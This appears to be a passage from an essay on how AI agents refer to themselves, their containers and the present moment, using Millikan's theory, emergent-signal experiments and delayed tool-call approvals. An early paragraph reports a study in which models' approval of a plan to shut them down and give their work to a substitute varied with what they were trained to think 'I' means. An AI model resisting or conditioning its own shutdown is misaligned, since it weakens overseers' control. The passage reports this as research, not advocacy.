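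A model's answer to what its "I" refers to can change with training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was them. The models said yes in fewer than 1 percent of responses. Hao and Ho then trained copies of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to. Copies taught that "I" refers to their weights accepted the other deployment as themselves 70 percent of the time, while copies taught that it refers to one running process never did.

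These answers partly repeat the training, which explicitly included the claim that another process running the same context is a different individual. A decision not covered in training is better evidence. The models had to approve or reject a plan to shut them down and give their work to a substitute. Those that identified with their weights approved in 74 percent of responses if the substitute was identical to them, but in 18 percent if it was an unrelated model. Before training, the figures were 47 and 58 percent.

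So what a model learns about the word "I" can affect what it chooses. But this doesn't show which view is correct, since the researchers could train the same model to accept any of several.

Millikan's account suggests looking at how the agent uses the words. A thought about "my container" does its job if it leads the agent to the container where its calls take effect. For her purposes, each transcript is more like a separate head, because each request contains one transcript and the network doesn't combine information from different agents' transcripts. The network is therefore not the right thinker here, even though it serves every agent. It can serve thousands of them without having to determine whose container a sentence is about, as long as their transcripts stay apart. An operator who moves a transcript can avoid the mistake about the backup by replacing "my container" with the container's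 name, or by adding a message that the container has changed.

### Several agents on a shared channel

Transcripts get mixed together if agents share a message board or a memory file. If five agents post "My container is nearly full", a reader can't tell from the word "my" who wrote each message and has to find out some other way, which is why Alvin had to sign his postcard. An instruction needs an addressee for the same reason, as the ticket for worker-3 did.

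If each agent has its own channel, however, the messages need no signature. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied signals that developed under these conditions. They asked whether agents that start without a language or a built-in concept of self would begin to communicate about themselves. Their agents were small networks that learned by trial and error, not language models.

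Two agents played a game of ten steps. Each had a private state with three possible values and saw it only at the start. At every step, each agent had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's, and both had to be correct to earn the shared reward. An agent could send one of six meaningless tokens per step or stay silent. The researchers trained ten pairs from scratch.

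Agents chose the correct action for their partner's state 91 percent of the time with messages and 33 percent of the time, which is chance, without them. The tokens carried information almost entirely about the sender's own state, and each pair invented its own code. When agents from different pairs were combined, messages on average did not help the receiver work out the sender's state, and in 51 of 90 combinations communication made performance worse.

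Wu and Xiao call these tokens indexical because they are mainly about the sender, follow the same rule in every context and are necessary for success. They acknowledge that the task made this predictable, since an agent's own state was what its partner needed to know. By Millikan's test the tokens are not indexical, because the receiver has only one partner and so never has to find out who sent a token before using it. The sender is an unarticulated constituent of the message, like the hive in a bee's dance.

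Another experiment gave each agent an echo of its last message, which was sometimes wrong. When the researchers forced the echo to differ from what the agent had meant to send, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. Agents whose feedback came from a different game didn't respond to such changes. In another version, each agent received its own token and its partner's, unlabeled and in random order. Changing the agent's own token still raised its rate of speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 points for changing its partner's. The agents had therefore learned to tell their own messages from their partner's without a sign for themselves, probably by comparing each token with the one they had meant to send.

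With only two agents, any token that isn't the receiver's own must be from its partner. A third agent would change this if the messages arrived unlabeled. Wu and Xiao express the condition as uncertainty that remains after the receiver has read the message and seen which channel it came from:

- H(sender | message, channel) > 0

If this holds, they argue, an efficient code needs one part for who is speaking and another for that agent's state. They compare the first part to the pronoun "I" and leave the experiment to future work.

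But "I" would not help here, because a token shared by all three agents would not reduce the receiver's uncertainty about who sent the message. The formula requires this part of the message to carry information about the sender's identity, so it must differ between senders, as names do. If the agents did develop such a code, it would look more like Millikan's private self-names made public than like a shared first-person pronoun.

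The study is also very small, with two agents and seven signals including silence, and it doesn't claim that the agents are conscious. It doesn't show that language models would develop similar codes. Language models have already learned "I" from human text, so it would be hard to tell whether they had invented anything.

In one variation of the game, an agent's state changed after the agent had reported it to its partner. The agent usually sent an update, and within two steps the partner's actions had mostly shifted to fit the new state. Until then, the partner acted on the old message, which had no part showing when it was true.

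### The time of a splash

Millikan's account of "now" explains how a sign can do without such a part. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* treats a full-size cross-stitch pattern as a scale drawing whose scale happens to be one to one. In other scale drawings, one centimeter may stand for one meter of a building or one millimeter of an insect.

The time and place of a beaver's tail splash, which sends other beavers under the water, represent the time and place of danger in the same way, so a splash an hour later would represent danger an hour later. Millikan also explains how the professor's thought gets him out of his chair. He intends to go to the meeting at noon and learns that it is noon, so he concludes that he is now going to the meeting. This conclusion both represents what he is doing and makes him do it.

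Time is therefore different from the self in her account. Nothing about a bee's dance could be varied to represent a different hive, but a beaver can splash at a different time, and this changes what the splash represents. The time of the splash is thus a sign for the time of the danger. But no part of the splash indicates how the two times are related, such as whether the danger is present or an hour away. Beavers don't need this information because they dive as soon as they hear the splash. If someone played them a recording three hours later, they would dive even though the danger had passed.

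### Approval after three hours

When the harness runs a tool call immediately, the call works like the splash. The command to delete build-2025.log contains no date or time, and the harness deletes the file moments after the model writes the command. The folder listing the model relied on is only seconds old.

Now suppose deletions need the user's approval. The model writes the command at nine in the morning, and the user doesn't see the request until noon. At eleven a colleague reruns the 2025 build, which writes new results to the same file. The user approves the command, and the harness deletes the colleague's results. The agent, the container and the text are the same as at nine, but the command runs at least three hours after the model wrote it.

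Programmers have long known this kind of failure as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that it has reappeared in agents' tool calls. In their example, an agent reads that a snapshot of some data has passed its checks and is ready for promotion to wider use. Before the agent's call takes effect, the snapshot's version number changes. The change could come from a routine audit, which doesn't matter, or from a failed check, which means the snapshot should not be promoted. A guard that compares version numbers would stop the call in both cases, while one that rechecks the snapshot's eligibility would stop it only after the failed check.

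The model could build a similar guard into the log-file command:

```
[ /app/logs/build-2025.log -ot /app/logs/build-2026.log ] && rm /app/logs/build-2025.log
```

When the shell runs the command, the part in brackets tests whether the 2025 log is older than the 2026 log. After the colleague's new build the test would fail, and her results would survive. A gap remains between the test and the deletion, but it is tiny compared with three hours. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes a more general remedy of this kind, in which a single tool replaces a risky pair of tool calls where the second relies on what the first checked.

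Some commands contain something closer to the word "now". For example, `find /app/logs -type f -mmin +60 -delete` deletes files unchanged in the last 60 minutes. If it runs at 9:00, it keeps a log last changed at 8:30, but if it runs at noon, it deletes that log too. The program has to read the clock to determine which files to delete, so by Millikan's test "the last 60 minutes" is indexical for the program. If the model wrote the cutoff as a date and time instead, a delay would not change the cutoff.

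To choose between these forms, the model has to consider the possible delay, and models have been poor at judging time. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that agents by default treat their situation as unchanging, however much time passes between messages. They asked people whether an assistant should answer a question from information already in the conversation or call a tool again, varying the time since the last message. They then scored how well the models' choices matched the people's, on a scale where random guessing gets 50 percent.

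Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing, which is unsurprising because the transcript didn't show how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. The models now had a sign for the time but made little use of it. Prompting helped most models only slightly, though further training on such cases looked more promising. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

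The cases of place, sender and time all suggest that a representation can leave out a term for something only while its consumer holds that thing's value fixed. For a command, this means that the harness must send everything from one source to one container, however many other agents the network serves. For time, the interval between writing the command and running it has to stay fixed, since the time itself is always changing.

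An operator can therefore handle delayed approvals without asking the model to put times in its commands. She can have the harness discard any call that has waited more than a minute, so that the model has to check the folder again before repeating the request. A colleague could still overwrite the log within that minute, but Millikan's theory allows for occasional failures like this. The beaver's splash also needs no sign for the delay, even though the danger has sometimes passed by the time the other beavers dive.
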